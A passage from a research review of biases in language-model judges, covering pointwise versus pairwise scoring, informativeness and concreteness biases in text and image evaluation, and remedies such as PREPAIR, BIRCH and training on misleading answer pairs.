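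Pointwise scores can hide differences that the judge can detect. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. Scores tied in 59.8 percent of 7,000 pairs, but GPT-5 called only 3.9 percent ties when it compared the same answers directly. In 3,662 pairs, the pointwise scores tied but a separate set of reference scores favored one answer. GPT-5's pairwise verdict was correct for 78.5 percent of those pairs. Landesberg studied real differences in quality, but pointwise scores could hide a preference for elaborate wording in the same way.

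Two other results suggest that a coarse scale isn't the whole explanation. One is from the test with broken formatting rules. When the difference between scores is small, rounding can turn a wrong ranking into a tie, but not into a correct ranking. If assertive wording affected pointwise scores as much as pairwise judgments, the faulty answers would often have tied or won under both methods, and pointwise accuracy would have fallen too.

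The other comes from Jeong and colleagues, who used LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. They also used probability-weighted scores, and no pair counted as a tie, so even a small shift could change the outcome. GPT-4o mini still picked the correct answer 78 percent of the time pointwise and 68 percent pairwise. This suggests that rounding isn't the only reason pointwise judging looked more robust, because these finer scores should otherwise have led to about as many errors as direct comparison.

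Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations for 100 incorrect pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge accurately described the weakness of the worse answer but chose it anyway. As the earlier work on explanations shows, the reasons a judge writes down may not be the ones that determined its verdict, but these errors can't all come from failing to notice the flaw. All of this supports the idea that judges give superficial features more weight when comparing answers, although neither the broken-rule test nor LLMBar isolates level of detail.

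### Analyzing each answer alone first

Scoring each answer separately would avoid the problem, but it can make the judge less accurate. On MT-Bench, where the answers aren't designed to mislead, Jeong and colleagues found that pairwise verdicts matched human choices much more often than pointwise scores did. Ties account for some of this gap, because the MT-Bench scores were whole numbers. But on another set of ordinary chat answers, with probability-weighted scores and no ties, GPT-4 was still 95.8 percent accurate pairwise and 88.6 percent pointwise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise found that asking which answer is better separates systems more reliably than asking for a score on a generic rubric. However, a reliable judge can still be biased, since one that always prefers the more elaborate answer will also rank systems very consistently.

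Jeong and colleagues proposed a compromise called PREPAIR, which adds pointwise reasoning to pairwise comparison. The judge analyzes each answer without seeing the other, then sees both answers and both analyses and picks the better answer. This takes one extra call to the judge per answer, but evaluators can reuse the analyses. Comparing 10 models adds only 10 analyses to the 45 comparisons per question.

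In one of their examples, the instruction is to give an example of artificial intelligence. One answer lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, medical diagnosis, automated trading and more, while the other describes a robot vacuum cleaner. The human label is the vacuum cleaner, because the instruction was to give a single example. When GPT-3.5 Turbo explained its reasoning with both answers in view, it chose the list because it was broader and more comprehensive. With PREPAIR, it wrote in its separate analysis that the list went beyond the instruction, and it chose the vacuum cleaner.

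The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human labels, in the order pointwise / pairwise / PREPAIR.

| Judge | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 / 36.1 / 54.2 | 51.6 / 60.7 / 61.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 / 68.0 / 78.1 | 61.7 / 67.2 / 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 / 77.7 / 80.9 | 54.6 / 67.9 / 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 85.9 / 86.2 | 52.3 / 69.4 / 69.5 |

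GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 36 percent on LLMBar-Adversarial, where random guessing would get 50 percent, so the attractive wrong answers were misleading it. PREPAIR raised its accuracy by 18 points but raised GPT-4o's by only 0.3. On MT-Bench, PREPAIR made GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 about 3 points less accurate and barely changed the other two. The paper also reports a large gain for Llama 3.1 8B, but it gives two pairwise baselines for that model, 48.6 and 61.4 percent, so the gain could be either 22 or 9 points.

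A control condition gives the most direct evidence that comparison matters. The judge wrote a separate explanation for each answer, in the same format as PREPAIR, but with both answers in view. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 37.6 percent this way, compared with 54.2 percent when it analyzed each answer alone. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 68.7 and 78.1 percent. GPT-4o scored 86.2 percent under both conditions.

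*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) later found much the same pattern when it compared 15 judging methods on 25 open models. PREPAIR had the best average accuracy, at 67.9 percent against 66.2 for plain pairwise judging. Nearly all of its advantage came from LLMBar-Adversarial, where it raised accuracy from 53.5 to 61.8 percent. On a set of summaries written to specific instructions, it lowered accuracy from 66.0 to 63.8 percent. PREPAIR helped weaker models most, and when each method used the model that suited it best, PREPAIR ranked only seventh.

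In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 11 open models. Accuracy rose from 61.7 to 71.5 percent on LLMBar-Adversarial but fell from 74.6 to 72.6 percent on MT-Bench. Several people worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent checks. Shi and colleagues got better results on both data sets by giving the judge a reference answer from GPT-4o and instructions for using it. Accuracy was then 74.9 percent on LLMBar-Adversarial and 76.7 percent on MT-Bench. This method requires a stronger model or a person to write the reference.

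*EigenBench* (2025), which compares how well models follow a written set of values, uses the same idea as PREPAIR. Its judge reflects on each response separately before choosing between them, and the paper reports that this reduces some forms of judge bias. But none of these studies tested PREPAIR on answers that follow the same formatting rules and differ only in how elaborate they are, so its effect on judges' preference between such answers is unknown.

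### Newer judges

Tripathi and colleagues tested four open-weight models from 2024 as judges. They left out GPT models because these strongly favored answers in a certain position, didn't give access to the necessary probabilities, and had written or edited the test answers. Since models made the edits, a judge's preference for a rewrite could partly be a preference for model-written prose. Two studies from 2026 ran similar tests on newer judges, but neither repeated the format-only task.

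Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested how judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the naturalness or overall quality of recorded speech. In one test, the two clips in each of 149 pairs had the same synthetic voice and the same meaning, but one was worded concisely and the other more richly. Five pairwise judges preferred the richer clip at an average rate of 0.71, where 0.5 means no preference and a tie counts as half. Human listeners, who heard 18 of these pairs, preferred it at a rate of 0.55, which is not clearly different from chance.

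Huo and colleagues also tested whether length explained the preference for richer clips. Adding silence to the concise clip or repeating its words didn't make it win, with rates of 0.41 and 0.46. When silence made the concise clip as long as the richer one, the judges still preferred the richer one at a rate of 0.70. Pointwise scores showed no consistent advantage for richer wording. The difference between pairwise and pointwise judging therefore isn't limited to small models from 2024, but a coarse scoring scale could still explain it. In another test, one judge gave clips identical pointwise scores at different volumes but preferred the louder clip when comparing them.

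The closest test for text is in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), which added source titles, citation markers or blocks of evidence to answers, but no relevant facts. The judges were asked simply which answer they preferred and could call a tie. On one data set, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 50.9 percent of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2 percent. Extra length didn't account for the effect. However, the prompt was less strict than the one about formatting, and a judge asked for a general preference could reasonably value an answer that looks easier to check.

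Stronger wording in the prompt made these judges use the tie option, but they also used it when one answer was better. Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of answers in which both reached the correct conclusion. In each pair, only one answer had citations, and that answer omitted or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Two annotators agreed that the complete answer was better in 91 pairs. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5 percent of the time and called nearly all the other pairs ties. Under the strictest prompt, which required ties for equally correct answers, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2 percent of the time.

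Zhao and colleagues had more success with two separate calls to the model. The first removes the citations and records each answer's conclusion, reasoning and missing steps, and the second compares those records. With this method, the three commercial judges chose the complete answer at least 97 percent of the time and never chose the worse one with citations. It costs more than five times as much as a single call. Because the first call lists what is missing from each answer, some of the judging may happen before the comparison.

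## Image questions where the fuller answer is wrong

A judge that compares two answers about a picture also receives the picture, so it can check the answers against it. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that judges often choose the more informative answer even when the picture contradicts it. In one example, the picture shows a park bench and the user asks for the name of the park. Answer A is that the name isn't visible. Answer B gives a name and adds, falsely, that it is inscribed on the bench. The judge chose B, but when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it replied that nothing in the picture indicated the park's name.

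### Pairs in which detail misleads

Zou and colleagues used two sets of answer pairs with human preferences. The larger has 7,756 pairs and comes from *MLLM-as-a-Judge* by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), where an MLLM is a multimodal large language model, here one that takes pictures as well as text. The questions in this set range from describing photographs to reading charts and solving mathematics problems. The other set, VL-RewardBench, has 1,247 pairs, chosen because several smaller models made errors on them.

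An answer counts as informative if it goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. GPT-4o read each question and both answers, without the picture, and picked the more informative answer. This divides the pairs into two groups. In the first, the human annotators preferred the more informative answer. In the second, they preferred the less informative one, so a judge that goes by detail will be misled. Informativeness bias is the difference in the judge's accuracy between the groups:

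IB = A₁ − A₂

Here A₁ is the accuracy when humans preferred the fuller answer, and A₂ is the accuracy on the misleading pairs. A judge that always picked the fuller answer would have a bias of 100 points. If m is the share of misleading pairs, the overall accuracy A is (1 − m)A₁ + mA₂, which gives

A₁ = A + m·IB and A₂ = A − (1 − m)·IB

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, 32 percent of the pairs are misleading, and GPT-4o has an accuracy of 66.45 percent and a bias of 59.0 points. Its accuracy is therefore about 26 percent on the misleading pairs, well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, and about 85 percent on the rest. If the two groups were equal in size, its overall accuracy would be about 56 percent.

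GPT-4o's score of 66 percent is unimpressive because humans usually preferred the fuller answer. Always picking that answer would be right 68 percent of the time, without using the images. None of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested matched that under the ordinary prompt, though the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came close at 67.6 percent.

By the same figures, GPT-4o picks the fuller answer 85 percent of the time when humans preferred it and 74 percent of the time when they didn't. Over all the pairs, it does so about 82 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the humans.

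A judge can have a large bias without judging poorly. If it couldn't make out the image at all, its best strategy would be to always pick the fuller answer, which would give it a bias of 100. So it matters whether the judge can see what is wrong with the fuller answer.

### Seeing the error and choosing it anyway

Zou and colleagues use examples like the park bench to support the claim that judges can see the error. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took correct answers and changed a visual detail, such as a color, a number or a position, while keeping the reasoning fluent. They then had judges compare the correct and altered versions, and separately asked the judges about the picture.

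Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 30.5 percent of the comparisons wrong. In 14.0 percent of all comparisons, it also got the direct question wrong. In the other 16.4 percent, it answered the direct question correctly but failed to prefer the correct answer. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, the last two figures were 9.4 and 14.1 percent. The experiment shows that these judges, both small models, can fail to use information they can extract from an image, but it does not show that detail is the reason, because the edits were not meant to make one answer more detailed than the other.

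Zou and colleagues also tested the judges without the picture. GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell by only one point, to 65.5 percent. Among the six judges, the largest drop was 2.9 points, and two did slightly better. On VL-RewardBench, the drops ranged from 1.9 to 4.0 points. Zou and colleagues conclude that the judges are nearly blind to images.

That seems too strong, because a small change in accuracy can hide many changed verdicts. A judge that picks the fuller answer more often gains accuracy on the 68 percent of pairs where humans preferred it and loses accuracy on the other 32 percent, so the two effects can nearly cancel out. Informativeness bias was larger without the picture, by up to 18.6 points. The picture also helped more on the misleading pairs, as one would expect if the judges made some use of it.

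Newer judges also differ widely in how much they rely on the picture. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had judges score single answers from 1 to 10, then score them again with a black image in place of the real one. The drop in score averaged 19 percent of the largest possible drop for GPT-5.1, 68 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning turned on and 91 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. At those rates, an answer that originally scored 9 would lose about 1.5, 5.4 and 7.3 points, respectively.

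### Equal length, unequal information

Fuller answers are usually longer, so a preference for length might produce the same pattern. Zou and colleagues measured length bias the same way, by comparing a judge's accuracy when humans preferred the longer answer with its accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. GPT-4o's length bias was 32.9 points, well below its informativeness bias. For text-only answers, *Judging the Judges* found that GPT-4o showed almost no preference between an answer and an expanded version of it.

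For a more direct test, Zou and colleagues told GPT-4o to lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating its content or making it wordier, without adding information. They kept only the pairs whose answers then differed in length by no more than five words. The table shows informativeness bias, in percentage points, before and after this step.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
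| GPT-4o | 59.0 → 44.6 | 58.6 → 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 → 33.7 | 31.6 → 26.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 52.9 → 40.2 | 55.4 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 60.2 → 36.7 | 60.6 → 42.3 |

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, about three quarters of GPT-4o's bias remained when the two answers had nearly the same number of words. The judges still favored the answer with more content, so word count can't be the main explanation. In the park example, answer A would still lack a name if it were made longer.

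It is harder to say exactly how much of the original bias came from length. Padding makes an answer repetitive, and a judge may reasonably mark it down for that, making the remaining bias look larger. The humans also stated their preferences before the padding, and might not have liked the padded answers as much. The five-word limit also removes some pairs, so the figures before and after come from slightly different sets. Cutting filler from the longer answer would be a useful second check, since it wouldn't make either answer worse.

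### A prompt that asks for detail

The baseline in this experiment follows the judging method of Chen and colleagues, in which the judge is instructed to weigh "relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, creativity, and the granularity of the responses". Granularity means the level of detail. Like the standard MT-Bench prompt, this one includes detail as a criterion but instructs the judge to ignore length, so preferring the fuller answer isn't a bias in itself. The prompt doesn't rank the factors, so in the park example, where accuracy favors answer A and granularity favors answer B, the judge has to decide how to weigh them.

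Many of the users' questions also ask for detail. In one, the user asks for a detailed analysis of a photographed book and wants to know, with reasons, what is written at the top of the left page. The human-preferred answer gives only the heading on that page. GPT-4o chose the other answer, which describes both pages at length but gets the main point wrong by mistaking a photo caption for the heading. One of GPT-4o's complaints about the short answer was fair, though, because the user had asked for analysis and reasons and the answer gave neither.

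The results therefore show that judges gave detail more weight than the human annotators did, though the instructions allowed it some weight. An answer that invents a park name should still lose to an honest one under any sensible weighting, because a false detail has no value to the user. But the 59-point bias includes closer calls as well as clear errors like preferring the invented name. To isolate judges' preference for detail when it isn't one of the criteria, they would have to be told to assess accuracy alone.

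In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges whether a single answer was correct according to the picture, on a four-step scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. They kept the answer the same and changed only the explanation attached to it. On average, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers that had no explanation, but only 29.7 percent when the same answers came with a plain justification. Explanations with nothing specific to the question made judges slightly more likely to reject answers, so extra words alone don't account for the effect.

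Explanations also reduced the rate at which judges rejected correct answers, from 23.3 to 12.6 percent. The judges became more willing to accept answers in general, but their average ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. As a result, overall accuracy fell by less than two points, even though the judges caught far fewer errors.

The effect also appeared on questions the judges found easy. They answered 93 percent of one such set correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84 to 77 percent.

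This is good evidence that judges respond to supporting text when they should be assessing only correctness, but weaker evidence about detail, because an explanation also argues for the answer. Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, including one that packs an argument with information. With explanations written by a model that could see the picture, that technique lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 14.4 points, while threats lowered it by 15.2. Dense information was therefore not unusually effective compared with other ways of supporting the answer.

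Two recent judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers included explanations than when they didn't. On a second data set, however, explanations did sway GPT-5.6 Luna toward wrong answers.

### Which labels count as correct

Informativeness bias depends on two sets of labels, GPT-4o's choice of the more informative answer and the humans' choice of the better one.

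GPT-4o's instructions for this task were to ignore correctness and consider "helpfulness, relevance, depth, and the level of detail". They also listed conciseness as part of informativeness, which works against detail. The resulting label is broader than level of detail, and perhaps closer to which answer looks better without the picture. Human annotators who followed the same instructions agreed with GPT-4o on 91 percent of a sample of 100 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 94 percent of 100 from VL-RewardBench. This shows that people and GPT-4o apply the instructions similarly, but not that the label measures detail alone.

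GPT-4o was also one of the judges. If it favors certain kinds of text, that could affect both its labels and its verdicts and inflate its bias score. This can't explain the main result, because LLaVA-1.6 34B had a slightly larger bias than GPT-4o, and Llama 3.2 Vision's was not much smaller.

Zou and colleagues measure a judge's accuracy by its agreement with human annotators, so the annotators' bias is zero by definition. For the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, the annotators were six of its own authors, who were instructed to disregard length. But Zou and colleagues found many mistakes in the human labels of the benchmarks they used, and corrected those they identified before running their tests.

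One of these mistakes is much like the park-bench error. A picture shows a long row of flags, and the user asks how many there are. One answer is that there are too many to count, and the other is 27, which is clearly too low. The original label favored 27. Human annotators can evidently prefer a specific but false answer too, and any such labels that remain would make judges with the same weakness look more accurate than they are. The corrections could also be biased, because researchers who expect fuller answers to mislead may find labels that wrongly favor those answers more easily than other mistakes.

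The annotators' preference for the less informative answer also doesn't prove that the fuller one is false, since they may have found it less relevant or less creative. GPT-4o's 26 percent on the misleading pairs therefore doesn't measure how often it rejects false statements.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

A judge can often answer the question correctly, so one remedy is to have it answer first and then compare both candidates with its answer. This works in the park bench example. For GPT-4o, it raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 26.3 to 31.8 percent but lowered it on the other pairs from 85.3 to 80.7 percent, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

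The judge's own answer may be too brief to be a good reference. In one case, the user asked for the make of a car, and both candidates correctly identified it as a Volkswagen. The fuller answer also inferred from a visible charging cable that the car was electric or hybrid. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had mentioned only the make in its own answer, so it dismissed the extra information as speculation and chose the shorter candidate, against the human label.

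Zou and colleagues designed BIRCH to avoid this by giving the judge a reference that is as informative as the candidates. It has three steps:

1. The judge checks each candidate against the picture, corrects errors and removes unsupported claims, with a note on what it removed and why. In one example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the exact model can't be confirmed.
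2. It merges the two corrected answers into one, called the anchor, keeping the valid details from both.
3. It compares the original candidates with the anchor, with the picture still in view, and picks the better one.

In the Volkswagen example, the anchor included the charging cable, and the judge chose the fuller answer. The table shows results on MLLM-as-a-Judge, first under the ordinary prompt and then with BIRCH. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last is in points.

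| Judge | Overall accuracy | Humans preferred the fuller answer | Misleading pairs | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 → 75.8 | 85.3 → 90.1 | 26.3 → 45.3 | 59.0 → 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 → 73.4 | 79.9 → 83.4 | 39.3 → 52.0 | 40.6 → 31.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 → 75.1 | 82.2 → 86.6 | 29.3 → 50.7 | 52.9 → 35.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.4 → 71.2 | 80.4 → 82.9 | 33.3 → 46.2 | 47.1 → 36.7 |
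| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 → 63.1 | 68.6 → 71.9 | 39.1 → 44.4 | 29.5 → 27.5 |

With BIRCH, accuracy rose for all eight judges on both benchmarks, by about 3 to 10 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 3 to 6 on VL-RewardBench. The weaker judges gained least, probably because they are worse at spotting errors about the picture. Phi-4-multimodal and the two older LLaVA models still scored below the 68 percent that a judge would get by always picking the fuller answer.

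BIRCH seems to work mainly by helping the judge tell good detail from bad, and it does little to reduce the judge's overall preference for detail. With BIRCH, GPT-4o picked the fuller answer 90 percent of the time when humans preferred it and 55 percent of the time when they didn't, so it was still wrong on most of the misleading pairs. The gap between these two rates was 35 points, compared with 12 under the ordinary prompt. Across all pairs, GPT-4o picked the fuller answer about 79 percent of the time with BIRCH, down from 82 percent under the ordinary prompt.

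The method adds only one call to the model, because the judge corrects and merges the answers in a single pass. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B, the extra call raised the average time per pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

Zou and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In the first, the anchor is wrong. A chart shows that a TikTok creator's videos had 5,200 million likes, but the fuller candidate gives the number as 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied the wrong number into its anchor and then chose the candidate that matched it. In the second, the anchor is right but the judge still chooses the wrong candidate. The user asks what is inside a balloon, and only the less detailed candidate answers, with "a light gas". GPT-4o included the gas in its anchor but chose the other candidate, which describes the balloon at length without mentioning what fills it.

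To check the anchors, Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 score their correctness. Anchors from Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.38, compared with 3.10 and 3.21 for the two original candidates. But an anchor combines the content of both candidates, so a model that favors fuller answers might score it higher for that reason.

Other remedies have the judge describe the picture first. Zou and colleagues had it write a caption before comparing the answers, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly, to 65.8 percent. In the park example, the caption didn't mention whether a name was visible, so the judge couldn't use it to check the invented name. In *MJ1* (2026), the judge also starts with observations about the images, but it then extracts the claims from each response and checks them against those observations.

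Prompting judges to take more care has had mixed results. Cai and colleagues told judges to decide conservatively, which raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5 8B's by 1.0. Lee and colleagues had judges inspect the question, picture and response separately before scoring, which raised GPT-5 mini's overall reliability on their benchmark from 0.612 to 0.645, where 1 is ideal.

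Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge by rewarding it for ranking correct answers first, answers with a visual error second, and answers with both a visual error and faulty reasoning last. Its error rate in their test fell from 23.5 to 14.3 percent. In just over half of the remaining errors, it could still answer the question about the picture correctly.

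## Wrong answers with specific-looking details

A judge given only text often has nothing to check a detail against, whereas the judge that accepted an invented name for a park had the picture. Concreteness bias is the tendency to give an answer more credit because it contains figures, citations or technical terms, whether or not they are correct. It is narrower than the informativeness bias found on image questions, since an answer can add a precise number without covering anything new.

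The name "concreteness bias" comes from *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024). They collected cases where judges preferred the worse of two answers, guessed what had attracted the judge and tested each guess on more examples. The tests supported six biases. Other candidates, such as a preference for bullet points or a friendly tone, did not mislead most of the judges. The final test set for concreteness bias has 14 pairs, with each answer less than twice as long as the other.

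One pair of answers is to the question "Is exercise good for mental health?" The better answer is that regular exercise can improve it. The worse one cites a 2019 study "published by the APA" and claims that 200 minutes of vigorous exercise a week reduces symptoms and can cure them. GPT-4o chose the better answer. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and three models built for judging (PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus 2) chose the one with the study. In its explanation, Auto-J rated that answer more accurate on the grounds that a reference adds credibility. A judge can't look up the study, but it could still have penalized the answer for claiming that exercise can cure symptoms.

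With every pair shown in both orders, GPT-4o was right 26 times out of 28, GPT-3.5 was right 17 times, and PandaLM was right 4 times. The pairs include examples that Park and colleagues had used to confirm the bias, so these scores are weak evidence of how often judges make the mistake on ordinary answers.

### Adding specifics to the weaker answer

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases and has 362 pairs for concreteness. It treats citations separately, as authority bias, so concreteness here mostly means figures and technical terms. In their example, the correct answer is that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the wrong one is that "0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90".

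The researchers built the test from 500 pairs of chatbot answers with a human preference, leaving out pairs in which the rejected answer was more than twice as long as the preferred one. Gemini 2.0 Flash then removed specifics from the preferred answer and added them to the rejected one, changing as little else as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the new versions, and the researchers dropped every pair on which it disagreed with the original human choice.

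The rejected answers are weaker but not necessarily wrong, and removing specifics from the preferred answer could remove part of what people liked about it. Two human experts checked 12 of the finished concreteness pairs and found that the preferred answer was still better in all of them, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. Because the filter removes any pair whose added specifics misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, the test may understate how often other strong judges fail.

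The bias rate is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewrite:

bias rate = (pairs judged correctly before and wrongly after) / (pairs judged correctly before)

Auto-J was right about roughly 233 of the original pairs and changed to the wrong answer on about 175 of those, a rate of 75.1 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right about roughly 287 and changed on about 5, or 1.7 percent. Zhou and colleagues exclude pairs that the judge got wrong from the start, to separate bias from a lack of knowledge or skill.

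The table shows results, as percentages, for three kinds of judge. Reward models are preference models that give each answer a single score without writing any text.

| Judge | Kind | Correct before the rewrite | Bias rate, concreteness | Bias rate, authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | general-purpose | 79.0 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general-purpose | 79.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| o4-mini | general-purpose | 84.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
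| DeepSeek-R1 | general-purpose | 82.9 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | general-purpose | 66.3 | 45.5 | 28.2 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | trained to judge | 60.8 | 68.6 | 62.5 |
| Auto-J 13B | trained to judge | 64.4 | 75.1 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | reward model | 81.2 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct RM | reward model | 82.0 | 18.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base RM | reward model | 76.0 | 38.2 | 11.7 |

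A judge that guessed at random would have a bias rate of 50 percent, since half of its initially correct verdicts would change on a second try. Auto-J and Prometheus are well above that, so the specific-looking details must be drawing them to the wrong answers. GPT-3.5's rate of 45.5 percent is harder to interpret by itself, but over all 12 biases it changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, and random changes would be far more balanced.

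The reward models score each answer alone, so the bias doesn't require a side-by-side comparison. Training seems to matter more. Skywork-Reward-V2 has a rate of 7.8 percent, compared with 38.2 percent for the Llama Base reward model, which is about the same size. Zhou and colleagues credit Skywork's larger and better-curated preference data. But the two also start from different base models, so this evidence is only suggestive.

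The design controls less well for length. The length limit applied to the original answers, and adding specifics to one while removing them from the other could easily widen the difference in length. But o4-mini had a bias rate of 30.5 percent on the benchmark's separate length test and only 5.6 percent on concreteness, so the concreteness test can't be measuring length bias alone. For Auto-J, which had a rate of 73.8 percent on the length test, extra words may explain a good part of the concreteness result.

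### Letting a model search for biases

Zhou and colleagues chose which biases to test in advance, whereas *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose them. Qwen2.5-72B rewrites the worse answer in each pair to display a bias from a starting list. When the judge picks that answer, it explains its choice and then expands on its reasoning. From these explanations, Qwen2.5-72B names the bias that may have caused the mistake.

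A judge's explanation often leaves out what decided its verdict, so a bias named this way is only a hypothesis. The test uses JudgeBench, a set of 620 answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Qwen2.5-72B rewrites each wrong answer to add the feature the judge is thought to favor, without changing the final answer. If the judge makes more errors on the rewritten pairs than on the originals, the bias is added to the list and the search continues.

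With Qwen2.5 1.5B as the judge, the search found "specificity bias", a preference for specific information even when general information is more relevant, and "falsifiability bias", a preference for detailed and specific answers even if they are false. Neither was among the seven biases on the starting list, which did include length and authority. In a separate run that started only from social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes, two of three judges showed "completeness bias", a preference for more comprehensive answers even when the question doesn't need the extra information.

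It is encouraging that a search without concreteness on its list found something so similar. The search wasn't completely blind, though, because the prompt for naming a bias includes length bias as its example. All three lists from the second run then include length bias, with the prompt's definition copied almost word for word.

The validation rule is also lenient, because any increase in errors is enough to pass. Qwen3-8B got 36.7 percent of the original pairs wrong. Its error rate rose substantially, to 46.4 percent, when the wrong answers looked more precise (labelled "accuracy bias" in the search). But "moral licensing" also passed with an error rate of 37.1 percent, the same rate Qwen3-8B had on the original pairs in a later round.

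To check whether length caused the errors, Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to about their original length on another benchmark, RewardBench. The rewrites had raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9 to 46.4 percent, and the cut lowered it to 27.9 percent. Mistral 7B's rate rose from 34.7 to 54.7 percent, then fell to 36.1 percent. Most of the increase disappeared after the cut, though they conclude that length isn't the key factor. The cut may also have removed the added details or the end of the answer, so the test can't separate those effects from the effect of length.

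Their harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, controls length better. Its wrong answers are on average only 8.4 percent longer than the originals, yet GPT-4o's error rate is 74.7 percent, compared with 36.7 percent on JudgeBench. They kept only rewrites that had fooled another judge, Qwen3-32B, in both answer orders, so this error rate is closer to a worst case than a typical one. The benchmark also mixes ten biases.

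### Invented references

Newer judges don't necessarily trust a reference. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) compared eight typed decision models with seven ordinary language-model judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. GPT-4 Turbo invented a book, a web address and a quotation for each answer in 150 pairs, and the researchers attached one of these to either the worse or the better answer.

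The median typed model was 66 percent accurate without citations. Its accuracy rose to 81 percent when the worse answer had a citation and fell to 41 percent when the better answer had one. The models were biased against whichever answer had the citation, and the 2026 language-model judges had a similar bias when it was on the better answer.

If the citations had appeared only on the worse answers, the typed models would have looked robust, or even improved. JudgeBiasBench adds specifics only to the weaker answer, so it can't distinguish a judge that ignores specifics from one that distrusts them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 1.7 percent could reflect either behavior.

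The judges may be right to distrust some of these citations. One attributes to Nelson Mandela a 1994 quotation that begins "The last step of the process would be: The bird leaves its nest." Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges are wrong to disfavor citations. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-5.5 chose the version with added citations 86 percent of the time. The two studies used different models, prompts and answers, but how credible the citations look may also help explain the difference in results.

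### Training judges on misleading pairs

Park and colleagues tried to correct the bias with 8,504 training pairs in which the bad answer looks better than the good one. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that displayed a particular bias, but these were not difficult enough. Two other methods worked better. In one, GPT-4 answers a similar but different question. For instance, when the instruction is to list ten ways to save energy, the bad answer is a polished, detailed list of ways to save water. In the other, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact or a missing part. The researchers discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right.

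They trained Llama 3 8B on about 268,000 ordinary human-preference examples, with and without the new pairs. Of the 28 concreteness verdicts, the model got 15 right before this training, 26 after training on the ordinary examples alone, and 28 with the new pairs added. Most of the gain came from the ordinary data. A reward model went from 28 correct verdicts to 26 after training with the new pairs. A single test pair can account for two verdicts, so neither of these two-verdict changes means much.

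The judge's agreement with human choices on MT-Bench rose from 73.7 to 77.9 percent. The reward model's overall accuracy on RewardBench also rose, from 85.8 to 89.8 percent, but its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 97.2 percent.

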